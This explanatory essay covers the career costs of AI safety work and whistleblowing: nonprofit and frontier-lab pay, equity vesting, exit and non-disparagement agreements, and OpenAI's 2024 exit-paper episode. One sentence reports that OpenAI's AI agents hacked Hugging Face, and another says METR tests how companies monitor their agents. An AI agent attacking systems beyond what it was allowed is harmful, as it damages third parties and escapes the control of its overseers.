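# The career costs of AI safety work, advocacy and whistleblowing, and how people weigh them

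## What can people lose by working on AI safety or speaking up about it?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Most people in it do research, test models or work on policy. Some campaign in public, and a few raise alarms from inside the companies that build the systems. Many of them could earn more elsewhere. Economists use the term "opportunity cost" for the value of the best alternative a person gives up, and for a skilled machine-learning researcher that alternative can be extremely well paid.

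Besides pay, someone who criticises an AI company or reports on it from inside may risk their job, shares they have already earned, their chances of another job in the field and, if they work abroad on a visa, their right to stay in the country. How much people actually lose varies a great deal and depends mainly on who employs them and exactly what they do.

### The employers, and how people move between them

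Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, pay the most. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for scarce researchers in 2025 drove pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those packages are extreme and don't show what an ordinary engineer gives up. These companies also have their own safety teams, so a person can work on AI safety without leaving the industry or taking a pay cut.

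Non-profits that research AI risks, evaluate models or argue for safety policy depend on charitable funding. Some have close contact with AI companies, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which evaluates the risk that humans lose control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does safety research. OpenAI let both examine internal records after its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

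Campaign groups push for laws or public pressure. Encode, for example, argued for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants many more people to do this sort of work, including investigative journalists, expert explainers and objecting employees as well as advocates. Universities supply research and policy advice. Stanford and Berkeley scholars did much of the work on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which named whistleblower protection as one of its key instruments for transparency. Governments hire people to test models, draft rules and advise legislators.

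People move among AI companies and safety organisations often enough that the field is more like one small labour market than a set of opposing camps. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts that Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood when METR contracted him to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that METR later hired him. A former xAI engineer now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). These individual cases don't establish a rate of movement, but they suggest why reputation matters so much in this field, because a former colleague can later be an auditor, a co-author or the person reading a job application.

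### Three acts with different costs

People who take a lower-paid safety job give up salary and equity (company shares or rights to them), along with whatever the extra savings would have made possible later. They have accused nobody, so an employer has little to punish and lawyers are rarely involved. A foreign worker may need the new employer to sponsor a visa. Time at a non-profit could help or hurt later job offers, since it adds to some parts of a person's career capital (skills, reputation, contacts, savings) and subtracts from others.

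An employee who criticises the industry in public may lose their job, miss out on later offers, and strain friendships with the people whose work they called dangerous. If they signed a promise not to criticise the company, they may also face a legal claim. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that "people are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

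Yet frontier companies tolerate more open dissent than most industries would. Curi describes largely permissive policies on what researchers may post online, and notes that several Anthropic employees endorsed a departing colleague's attack on the company's safety practices while still working there. Being hard to replace protects these researchers. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that strikers would have the same protection, because companies are reluctant to fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable researchers at once. The argument is weaker for a single employee, and weaker still for one whose skills are easier to replace. Critics who have never worked for a frontier company, such as academics and campaigners, have no job there to lose, though they may want one some day.

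Reporting from inside means telling a manager, a board, a regulator or a court about specific wrongdoing or danger. Legal bills become likely here because the evidence usually consists of internal documents, and the employee may need a lawyer just to learn what they may hand over. The employee also risks dismissal. A dismissed foreigner on an H-1B visa, the common US permit for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A long dispute can wear down a person's health and isolate them from colleagues. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, argue that fear of legal, financial and reputational consequences can be enough to keep insiders quiet. This silence is called a chilling effect when the fear comes from seeing others punished.

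One person can do more than one of these things. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a formal internal disclosure about a contract clause in September 2026, resigned in October and then posted the clause online.

### Forgone, forfeited and at risk

Accounts of sacrifice in AI tend to treat different kinds of loss as the same. It helps to distinguish between losing something a person already had and missing out on something they never had.

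Forgone income is money a person could have earned but never received. For example, an engineer who turns down $400,000 a year at a frontier company to take $150,000 at a safety non-profit forgoes $250,000 a year before tax. That may be a serious sacrifice, although nobody took the money from her.

People can lose property they have already earned. Suppose a researcher resigns holding $1 million of shares that he fully owns. The company asks him to promise never to criticise it, he refuses, and the company cancels the shares.

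A risk is a loss that may not happen. Suppose an employee reports a concealed safety failure to a regulator. She estimates that she has a one in five chance of being dismissed, and that dismissal would cost her $300,000 before she found comparable work. Her expected loss is 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000, but she will actually lose either nothing or $300,000. The expected loss is therefore a poor guide to whether she can afford the risk if her runway (the time she can live on savings without a salary) is only three months.

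Two of the best-known cases show the difference between forgoing future equity and forfeiting equity already earned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before any of his shares had vested, so he gave up equity he did not yet own. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked forfeiting nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned at OpenAI, but the company backed down. On these accounts, neither man forfeited property, although both knowingly accepted a large financial cost or the risk of one.

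### When shares belong to the employee

Companies usually transfer promised equity to employees over time, on a vesting schedule. A cliff is the minimum time an employee must work there before any of it vests. Suppose a grant of 4,800 shares vests over four years with a one-year cliff. An employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, while one who stays twelve months gets 1,200 shares at once and another 100 every month after that. Cliffs can be shorter. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's was six months.

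Unvested shares are income that an employee forgoes by leaving, while vested shares are property the employee already owns. Share plans often obscure this distinction by using the word "forfeit" for unvested shares that lapse on departure.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to turn into cash, because no stock exchange trades them. Holders usually sell them through a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers. Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer* explains that the price is fixed in advance, holders typically have 20 business days to decide how much to sell, and the company sets the criteria for who may take part. The law firm Cooley explains on its site Cooley GO that the buyer may be the company itself, using cash from a recent funding round or a surplus, or an investor who wants a larger stake.

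The company's control over who is eligible to sell shares matters for critics. A former employee whom the company leaves out keeps every share but cannot turn them into cash, perhaps for years, and bears the risk that they lose value in the meantime. This is less of a problem once a company goes public, because shareholders can then sell on the exchange, usually after an initial waiting period. Zvi, in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI, noted Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026.

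### Promises of silence, and dismissal without a stated cause

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement promises not to disclose the company's private information, even while praising its work. If they sign a non-disparagement agreement, they promise not to criticise the company, which can include criticism based entirely on public facts. An ex-employee who calls the company reckless after reading its published safety report may have broken a non-disparagement agreement without revealing any secret.

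The same document can contain both promises. Kirsch found the ban on criticism in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". After staff protests, a Google executive told employees that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, IBTimes UK reported, though existing contracts did not change.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements can also stop employees from raising many concerns, even without a ban on criticism. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality terms "block us from voicing our concerns". Labs do need their staff to keep secrets such as model designs, so the dispute is over how much the agreements should cover.

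Many of the people in these disputes work in the United States, where employment is mostly "at will", meaning that either the employer or the employee can end it at any time, for any legal reason or none. The National Conference of State Legislatures notes that every state except Montana presumes this arrangement, while most countries require cause for dismissal. According to Thomson Reuters, 42 states bar dismissals that violate public policy, which can include firing someone for certain kinds of whistleblowing. But because employers don't have to give a reason, a dismissed employee may not know why they were fired, and one who suspects retaliation has to show what the real motive was.

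### Who counts as a whistleblower

Here, a whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it. A clear example is the Microsoft engineer who told the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in 2024 that the company's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. A public critic warns about a company or the industry without disclosing specific hidden wrongdoing.

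The press uses the word "whistleblower" far more loosely. Axios used it in a headline about Coxon, as did NDTV in *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. That makes him a public critic rather than a whistleblower, though this doesn't discredit him or his warning.

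Other cases are less clear. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his safety team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the processing power its research needed. Axios reported his remarks in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He disclosed inside information about the company's priorities but did not describe any rule being broken.

There is a serious case for a wider definition. The *Right to Warn* signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. If the law lags behind the technology, protecting only reports of illegal acts will leave out the most important warnings. Sayidali and her co-authors favour a US Senate bill that would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. British law already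 covers some dangers to health and safety, so the same warning might be legally protected in London but not in San Francisco.

Using the word "whistleblower" loosely can mislead employees about whether they are protected, because protection depends on what they disclosed and to whom. It can also hurt people even when it is meant as praise. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and all three deny sharing any secrets. Calling them whistleblowers, in the popular sense of people who leak, would imply that the company's allegation is true.

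### From Google in 2020 to the disputes of 2026

The issue first drew wide attention when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 and 2021 in disputed circumstances. Concern at the time centred on bias and the harms of large language models. By 2024 catastrophic risk had become the main concern. That year OpenAI broke up its long-term safety team and faced a row over its exit agreements, and the *Right to Warn* letter was published. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

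Disputes became more frequent in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers had publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in February. The former xAI engineer's lawsuit over his dismissal became public in June, and Coxon resigned in September. The three OpenAI dismissals came in October, when Liguori and Kirsch also announced their departures from Google DeepMind over its military work. Grassley's bill was still pending in Congress in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

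## How much pay does non-profit safety work cost?

A researcher who turns down a frontier AI company for one of the best-paying safety non-profits mainly gives up equity, because both now advertise similar base salaries for safety research. People who join smaller or poorer organisations can lose a large part of their salary as well. Some ordinary software engineers and many academics would get a raise by moving to a safety non-profit.

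### What safety non-profits pay

METR, the evaluation non-profit, has the best-documented pay. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" without giving figures, but it does give them in individual job adverts. In 2026 a job board listed METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, a research role in Berkeley, at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. The range was the same in August for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. In October METR offered up to $579,000 for *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, a role for security engineers with at least seven years' experience.

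In May 2024 METR was offering research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The bottom of the range has since risen by nearly 60% and the top by about a fifth. A research advert still on METR's hiring site in April 2025 offered less, $158,000 to $276,000, which would suggest that pay nearly doubled in little more than a year. But METR probably wrote that advert in late 2023 or early 2024, since it describes as recent a policy that Anthropic published in September 2023.

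US charities must file accounts every year, which makes it possible to check advertised salary ranges against what staff actually receive. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces METR's filing for 2024, METR paid eleven named staff between $141,577 and $243,560. Six of them also received money from a related organisation. Counting both, ten of the eleven earned between about $216,000 and $268,000, so even the best paid earned less than the bottom of METR's 2026 research range. Raises since 2024 probably explain part of the difference. The 2026 range is therefore decent evidence of what METR will offer a new researcher now, but it doesn't reliably show what people who joined earlier have given up or gained.

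Other organisations pay less. In May 2026, the job board Jobera listed senior research scientists at the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with advocacy, at $200,000 to $250,000, and senior research engineers at $170,000 to $230,000. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*, which collected the 2019–2023 filings of many AI safety and effective altruism organisations, found that pay clustered around $178,000 in 2023. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and its donors have funded much of the AI safety field.) It also found that similar organisations, such as Redwood Research and the safety research group FAR.AI, paid very different amounts for equivalent roles.

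Kidd's figure probably overstates typical pay. US charities have to name their officers and their highest-paid employees earning above $100,000, so most junior staff don't appear. Kidd doubts that the missing people change the medians much, but a charity with forty employees may name only a dozen.

There are far fewer public pay figures for policy and campaign work. One member of METR's policy staff received about $252,000 in 2024 from METR and the related organisation together, close to what METR's technical staff earned. METR is unusually well funded, though, so its salaries are a poor guide to what a small campaign group pays. Governments usually have less freedom to match an outside offer. The General Schedule, the main US civil-service pay scale, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, although agencies can pay some specialists more under special rules.

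### What frontier companies pay

Anthropic's base pay for safety researchers overlaps almost entirely with METR's. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a San Francisco job testing and improving the safety of its models, paid a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000. By March the range was $350,000 to $500,000. Its midpoint, $425,000, is $30,500 more than the $394,500 midpoint of METR's research range.

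Visa records support this. Employers sponsoring a foreign worker on an H-1B visa must state the salary, excluding equity and signing bonuses. The American Bazaar reported that filings for the first quarter of 2025 showed an average of $292,115 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic. The samples are small, but the figures come from legal filings rather than adverts or rumour.

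Citing the Wall Street Journal, Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received that average in 2025. Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about a sixth as much, adjusted for inflation. OpenAI's stock awards come on top of salaries that start above $200,000 for many roles, and Calcalist reported one-time bonuses that in some cases reached several million dollars per employee. The median employee may have received much less stock than the average, because a few very large grants can raise the average substantially.

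*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that annual pay for AI research jobs ranges from about $50,000 for postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), through about $1 million for ordinary researchers at frontier companies, to more than $30 million for a handful of stars. These are ballpark figures, as Epoch AI says. The $1 million figure comes from two middle grades of OpenAI researcher on Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their own pay, and the figure for stars comes from news reports.

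These sources conflict somewhat. Epoch AI's $1 million covers salary and shares together, while Fore's average is $1.5 million for shares alone and includes people who aren't researchers. A few very large share grants could have raised Fore's average, or people could have reported their pay to Levels.fyi at an older, lower valuation. Either way, $1 million is a reasonable round number for a mid-level researcher's pay at OpenAI, but it's less certain for other frontier companies.

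### The gap over four years

Suppose a researcher can choose between a job at METR that pays $394,500 a year and one at a frontier company that offers $1 million a year, half in cash and half in shares. If she chooses METR, on paper she gives up $605,500 a year before tax, or about $2.4 million over four years.

But shares in a private company are hard to sell, so suppose she counts them at 50% of their face value. The company's offer is then worth $500,000 + 0.5 × $500,000 = $750,000 a year to her, and the four-year gap falls to about $1.4 million. The result depends heavily on that one assumption:

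| What the shares turn out to be worth | Company pay per year | Gap per year | Gap over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $105,500 | $422,000 |
| Half their face value | $750,000 | $355,500 | $1,422,000 |
| Their face value | $1,000,000 | $605,500 | $2,422,000 |
| Twice their face value | $1,500,000 | $1,105,500 | $4,422,000 |

Discounting the shares is prudent for someone who needs the money soon, but it may understate how much pay they give up, since shares in successful AI companies have multiplied in value over the past few years. Tax narrows the gap in every row, because the higher income is usually taxed at a higher rate.

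The pay gap also depends on which non-profit she joins. If the same researcher took a job at $178,000, around which the salaries in Kidd's filings cluster, the gap at face value would be about $3.3 million over four years. The $500,000 in cash is the top of Anthropic's advertised range for alignment researchers. If her package had less cash and more shares, her loss would depend even more on the share price.

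An ordinary software engineer can earn more by moving to a safety non-profit. METR's *Senior Software Engineer* page, archived in November 2025, listed a salary range of $240,558 to $318,138, with a midpoint of about $279,000. An engineer earning $220,000 at an ordinary software firm would gain about $59,000 a year at that midpoint, or $237,000 over four years. The same engineer would lose about $20,000 a year at the midpoint of the Center for AI Safety's range for senior research engineers.

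However, his current salary may be the wrong comparison, because an engineer who passes METR's work tests and interviews might well pass OpenAI's. If so, he could get a raise by joining METR and still earn much less than he could at OpenAI. Many good engineers couldn't get an offer from a frontier lab, or wouldn't take one, so for them current salary is the right comparison.

Academics have the most to gain. A postdoc earning $50,000, Epoch AI's figure, who moved to a $178,000 non-profit job would be $512,000 better off over four years. An assistant professor on an assumed $150,000 would earn $50,000 a year more at the bottom of the Center for AI Safety's pay range for senior research scientists, but she would give up her chance of tenure, which is close to a job for life. She could still be making a financial sacrifice if she values that security more than the raise, or if a frontier company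 would otherwise have hired her.

### What else changes with the job

Safety researchers at non-profits used to be unable to study the most capable models until companies released them, but this has largely changed at METR. Its security engineers protect systems that run early versions of unreleased models. According to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, the organisation has also started placing its researchers inside frontier companies to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their own AI agents. Few non-profits have this access, and the companies can presumably withdraw it, whereas an Anthropic employee doesn't have to negotiate for it.

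Money is also the main limit on non-profits' computing power. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, encourages the groups it supports to plan larger computing budgets. Anthropic tells applicants that the most important AI research will be "big science", done by one large team on a few big projects. A researcher who agrees will probably find a non-profit frustrating even if it pays well.

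A junior researcher may learn more at a company, which has more senior people to learn from. Anthropic's alignment researchers work with separate teams for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), fine-tuning and adversarial testing. METR had only about 20 people when it advertised for senior software engineers, but it pays for professional development and management coaching, and people in small teams often get responsibility early.

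Safety researchers at companies and non-profits differ less in their freedom to publish than one might expect. Anthropic asks its alignment researchers to contribute to papers and blog posts, so they can build a public record. But the results of expensive experiments are trade secrets that competitors would pay to know, as Epoch AI points out. METR's researchers also have to keep the companies' secrets as a condition of access.

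Foreign workers may find a non-profit easier to join. METR says it can probably sponsor a "cap-exempt" H-1B visa, which avoids the annual lottery that most companies' applicants must enter. Moving to an ordinary company later can be harder, because a worker who never went through the lottery generally has to do so first.

Job security is usually worse at non-profits. Donations made up 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024, and it ended that year with net assets of $5.4 million against annual spending of $8.2 million, enough for about eight months. Larger organisations can spread the risk across funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several backers, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. But much of the field's money comes from a single source. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving's staff expected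 to give about $1 billion from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, to AI work in 2026. If Good Ventures changed its priorities, many safety researchers could lose their jobs at about the same time and have to look for work in the same small field.

### Why people accept or refuse

There seems to be no good survey of why people accept or refuse jobs at AI safety non-profits. The closest evidence is in *Public service announcement*, by AIM, a charity incubator that works on problems such as poverty and factory farming. AIM used to pay all its staff roughly £42,000 to £55,000. At least three times in 18 months, it lost its preferred candidate over a pay difference of about £5,000 a year. Salary was also the most common reason promising people gave for rejecting its approaches.

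In April 2026 AIM surveyed the people who had accepted. 47% of them relied financially on a partner, family or friends, and 88% were saving less than they wanted. Yet 94% still supported basing pay on need rather than on seniority or market rates. AIM then raised its London range to £40,000–£90,000 and let staff name their own salary. The average salary rose by about £10,000, and requests stayed well below the maximum.

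AIM has just over twenty staff, so each percentage represents very few people, all of whom had chosen to work somewhere well known for low pay. They also lack a machine-learning researcher's job options. AIM's new salary ceiling is about a third of the £250,000 to £270,000 listed in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026). The survey is better evidence about people whose salaries barely cover their needs than about people choosing between two comfortable salaries.

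There are only anecdotes for that second group, and they differ. A commenter on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, wrote that he and many others had taken pay cuts of well over 70% to do such work. He didn't think this deserved much credit, because work that matches one's values is worth a large pay cut even for selfish reasons. The post itself describes encounters with early-career people in Britain for whom these jobs were among the best-paid they could get. Both accounts can be true, because the people who took pay cuts could have had highly paid careers in technology or finance, while the others were just starting out.

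### Should non-profits pay more?

*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* points out that an employer that holds wages down should expect a shortage of workers, so an organisation that complains it can't find talent should consider paying more. *Remuneration in effective altruism* adds that altruists respond to money like other people, perhaps more than they admit, and that the recruitment benefit of higher pay probably outweighs its cost.

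Some of the people who run and fund safety organisations agree. Barnes, who heads METR, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it needs people who might otherwise join frontier companies, and that fundraising partly limits how many it can hire. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes encouraging its grantees to budget for "higher salaries to compete for top talent".

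*Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid, here is why* argues instead that these jobs already pay too much. A commenter on that post replied that the organisations pay more than other charities but less than their staff could earn in software or consulting. Much of the disagreement depends on which comparison people prefer, since $394,500 will seem astonishingly high to someone who gives to charities abroad but low to a recruiter at OpenAI.

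Cost limits how much non-profits can raise pay. Pay accounted for about half of METR's spending in 2024, so raising every salary by 50% would have added about $2 million, a quarter of its budget. Closing the illustrative pay gap of $605,500 for 100 researchers would cost about $61 million a year. That is about as much as Longview Philanthropy, another funder of AI safety work, gave away in 2025 ($60 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*). Closing the gap for 1,000 researchers would cost about $606 million a year, well over half of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. Paying one star researcher $30 million a year would take more than twice METR's 2024 revenue.

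Non-profits may not need the highest-paid researchers. Epoch AI attributes much of the extreme pay to the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect". When one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace them, a small difference in ability produces a very large one in pay. A non-profit that hires the next-best researcher may then lose little quality. This is only a plausible guess, because Epoch AI says nobody has a good way to measure how much better the top researchers are.

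Higher pay could also make non-profits bid against each other. If the number of capable safety researchers is fixed in the short run, a raise at one organisation mostly draws staff from another, and donors pay more for the same work. This argument is weaker when a raise attracts someone from outside the field or keeps someone from leaving it, which are the cases Barnes is worried about.

*The dangers of high salaries* argues that moderate pay screens out people who care less about the mission. This would matter because researchers often choose their own questions and managers tend to hire people like themselves, so an organisation could drift from its purpose without anyone deciding that it should. The post's concern was that salaries of $150,000 and above would become routine, and METR's current salary range for research roles starts at nearly twice that.

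In reply, one commenter cited research led by Lucius Caviola, which found only a weak correlation, about 0.24, between people's willingness to give up resources for others and their concern to help in the most effective way. Someone who accepts low pay may therefore be generous without having good judgement about what to work on. Another commenter objected that 0.24 is fairly large for personality research, and that the way the researchers built their scales makes the number hard to interpret. The post's author accepted that he had been equating willingness to work for less with sharing an organisation's values. He still thought this willingness was useful evidence of shared values, since applicants can learn to say the right things in an interview.

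AIM's experience is a more serious problem for the argument. It found that low pay also selected for people who could afford it because they had savings, family money or a higher-earning partner. The same pay would have screened out an equally committed applicant with children or debts. AIM still favours pay restraint, but concluded that "a salary that nobody suitable will accept buys no value at all".

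High pay funded by the AI industry could also compromise a non-profit's independence. METR accepts donations from individual employees of frontier companies, with some restrictions, and Barnes concedes that it isn't immune from conflicting incentives. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside non-profits, or $150,000 each. An evaluator that used such money to match company salaries would rely partly on funding from the companies it evaluates or their employees.

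The case for raising pay is strongest for lower-paid jobs, where a few thousand pounds can decide whether someone takes the job and where low pay excludes people with families. It's also fairly strong for experienced researchers whom a non-profit can recruit with a good base salary, as METR now tries to do. Trying to match the equity that frontier companies offer as well would be a mistake for most organisations, because they would spend a great deal on a few people and a company whose shares were rising could still outbid them.

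## How do company shares and exit agreements put a price on criticism?

Equity is the part of a frontier company's pay that non-profits can't match, and it also gives the company leverage over people who have already left. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose all their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of the first press report, and no one is known to have lost shares because of it.

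Shares also make it costly to leave and speak in more ordinary ways, through the timing of vesting and the difficulty of selling.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Piper (2024) revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article on the news site Vox. Five days later, Vox published a second report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

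OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a kind of equity that entitled the holder to a share of future profits. Many employees earned more in units than in salary. The paperwork staff signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose even their vested units. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, so even someone who read the paperwork closely had little reason to worry about that requirement.

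The release that OpenAI sent to departing employees went much further. Besides waiving legal claims, they had to accept new confidentiality terms, take disputes to private arbitration, and agree not to recruit former colleagues or ever criticise OpenAI. Employers usually offer extra severance pay for such promises, but OpenAI offered only the equity that these employees had already earned.

The company also gave departing employees little time to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the equity clause allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to have the documents reviewed, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is a short time to find an employment lawyer, let alone get useful advice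 from one, and most people signed.

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he couldn't sell them in future tender offers unless he signed. Those offers were the main way to turn the units into cash.

Suppose a departing employee has $1 million of vested units. If the company cancels them, she loses $1 million. If it shuts her out of tender offers, she still owns the units but can't turn them into cash, and they could eventually be worth $2 million or nothing. Exclusion is the milder penalty for someone with plenty of savings, but it's nearly as bad as cancellation for someone who needs the money now, perhaps to live on while looking for work.

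OpenAI's power to do this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity. They gave the company absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also allowed it to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, so on paper an employee fired for raising a concern was even more exposed than one who resigned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might have refused to enforce some of these terms, but a departing employee would have had to risk losing the equity to challenge them.

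The agreement's confidentiality terms covered the agreement itself, so anyone who signed it would break it by acknowledging that it existed. OpenAI's public apologies didn't explain why it wanted this secrecy, which kept new recruits from learning what they would have to sign when they left and stopped departing employees from discussing with each other how to respond.

The secrecy of these agreements also made silence misleading. If a respected researcher leaves a company without criticizing it, outsiders may reasonably assume she has no serious complaint. A commenter on *simeon_c's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued that people with secret non-disparagement agreements should probably not hold roles where others might take their silence about a company as a good sign. That seems right, although outsiders would have trouble applying the rule to people who can't admit they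 signed one.

Piper said the agreement was why so few former OpenAI employees would talk about the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety team. It was probably a large part of the reason, but it didn't stop Leike from publicly criticising OpenAI's priorities within days of leaving.

### What OpenAI said and changed

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a new policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Sources close to the company told her it was new.

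The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make these explanations hard to accept in full. In April 2023, Altman signed the incorporation documents, which included clauses on cancelling equity. He may not have read them, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. Kwon has less of an excuse, because his signature was on a separation letter that plainly required the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

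OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested equity, and that may well be true. The threat worked anyway, because most departing employees signed their exit agreements. They stood to lose several years' pay and had no way to know that the company wouldn't carry out the threat.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms they had agreed to, or the non-solicitation terms that banned them from recruiting colleagues. A spokesperson said the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

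The one exception was that OpenAI did not release people whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was freeing "a majority" of past employees. This is only a guess, but mutual agreements are usually negotiated, so the people still under one may include some of the most senior leavers.

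OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they went to work, and that the company didn't expect this to change. That answer addresses people who join a competitor, but it doesn't rule out excluding someone who refuses to sign a document or criticises the company. OpenAI had made no commitment on either point when Vox published the papers.

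### Daniel Kokotajlo kept his equity

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and part of his job was forecasting AI progress. The NZ Herald, reprinting a New York Times report, says he came to think the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and devote more of its effort to guarding against risks. He said that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. In April 2024 he resigned, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

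He then refused to sign the exit papers. In replies to simeon_c, he explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing the company's secrets, but he could explain publicly why he had lost confidence in OpenAI, which the exit agreement would have forbidden.

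Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to another user that his family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. He later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. These figures suggest that his family would have had about $2 million with the equity ($1.7 million ÷ 0.85) and about $300,000 without it.

TIME put the equity at about $2 million. Estimates can differ by a few hundred thousand dollars because units in a private company have no daily market price. By either estimate, he was risking most of what his family owned, though he told people not to worry about them. He wasn't sure at the time that the sacrifice was worth it.

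Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI's memo of 23 May covered people who had refused to sign, and he confirmed that month that he still had his vested units. Many accounts leave this out. Piper's first story reported that he had to surrender the equity, which he believed at the time, and TIME's September 2024 profile describes his refusal without mentioning that he kept his units.

simeon_c later credited Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to give Kokotajlo's units back, but OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled any. The dates favour OpenAI's version. If the 60 days ran from Kokotajlo's departure in April, they would have ended between 31 May and 29 June, after the company had backed down. He could therefore have sincerely believed that he had lost the equity while it was still formally his.

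Press attention probably saved his equity. The company had been sending departing employees written threats that spring and stopped only after the story broke. His case is good evidence that someone was willing to give up about $1.7 million to stay free to criticise his employer, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a person who refused the agreement in 2021, when no journalist knew about it.

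### Jacob Coxon left before he owned any Anthropic shares

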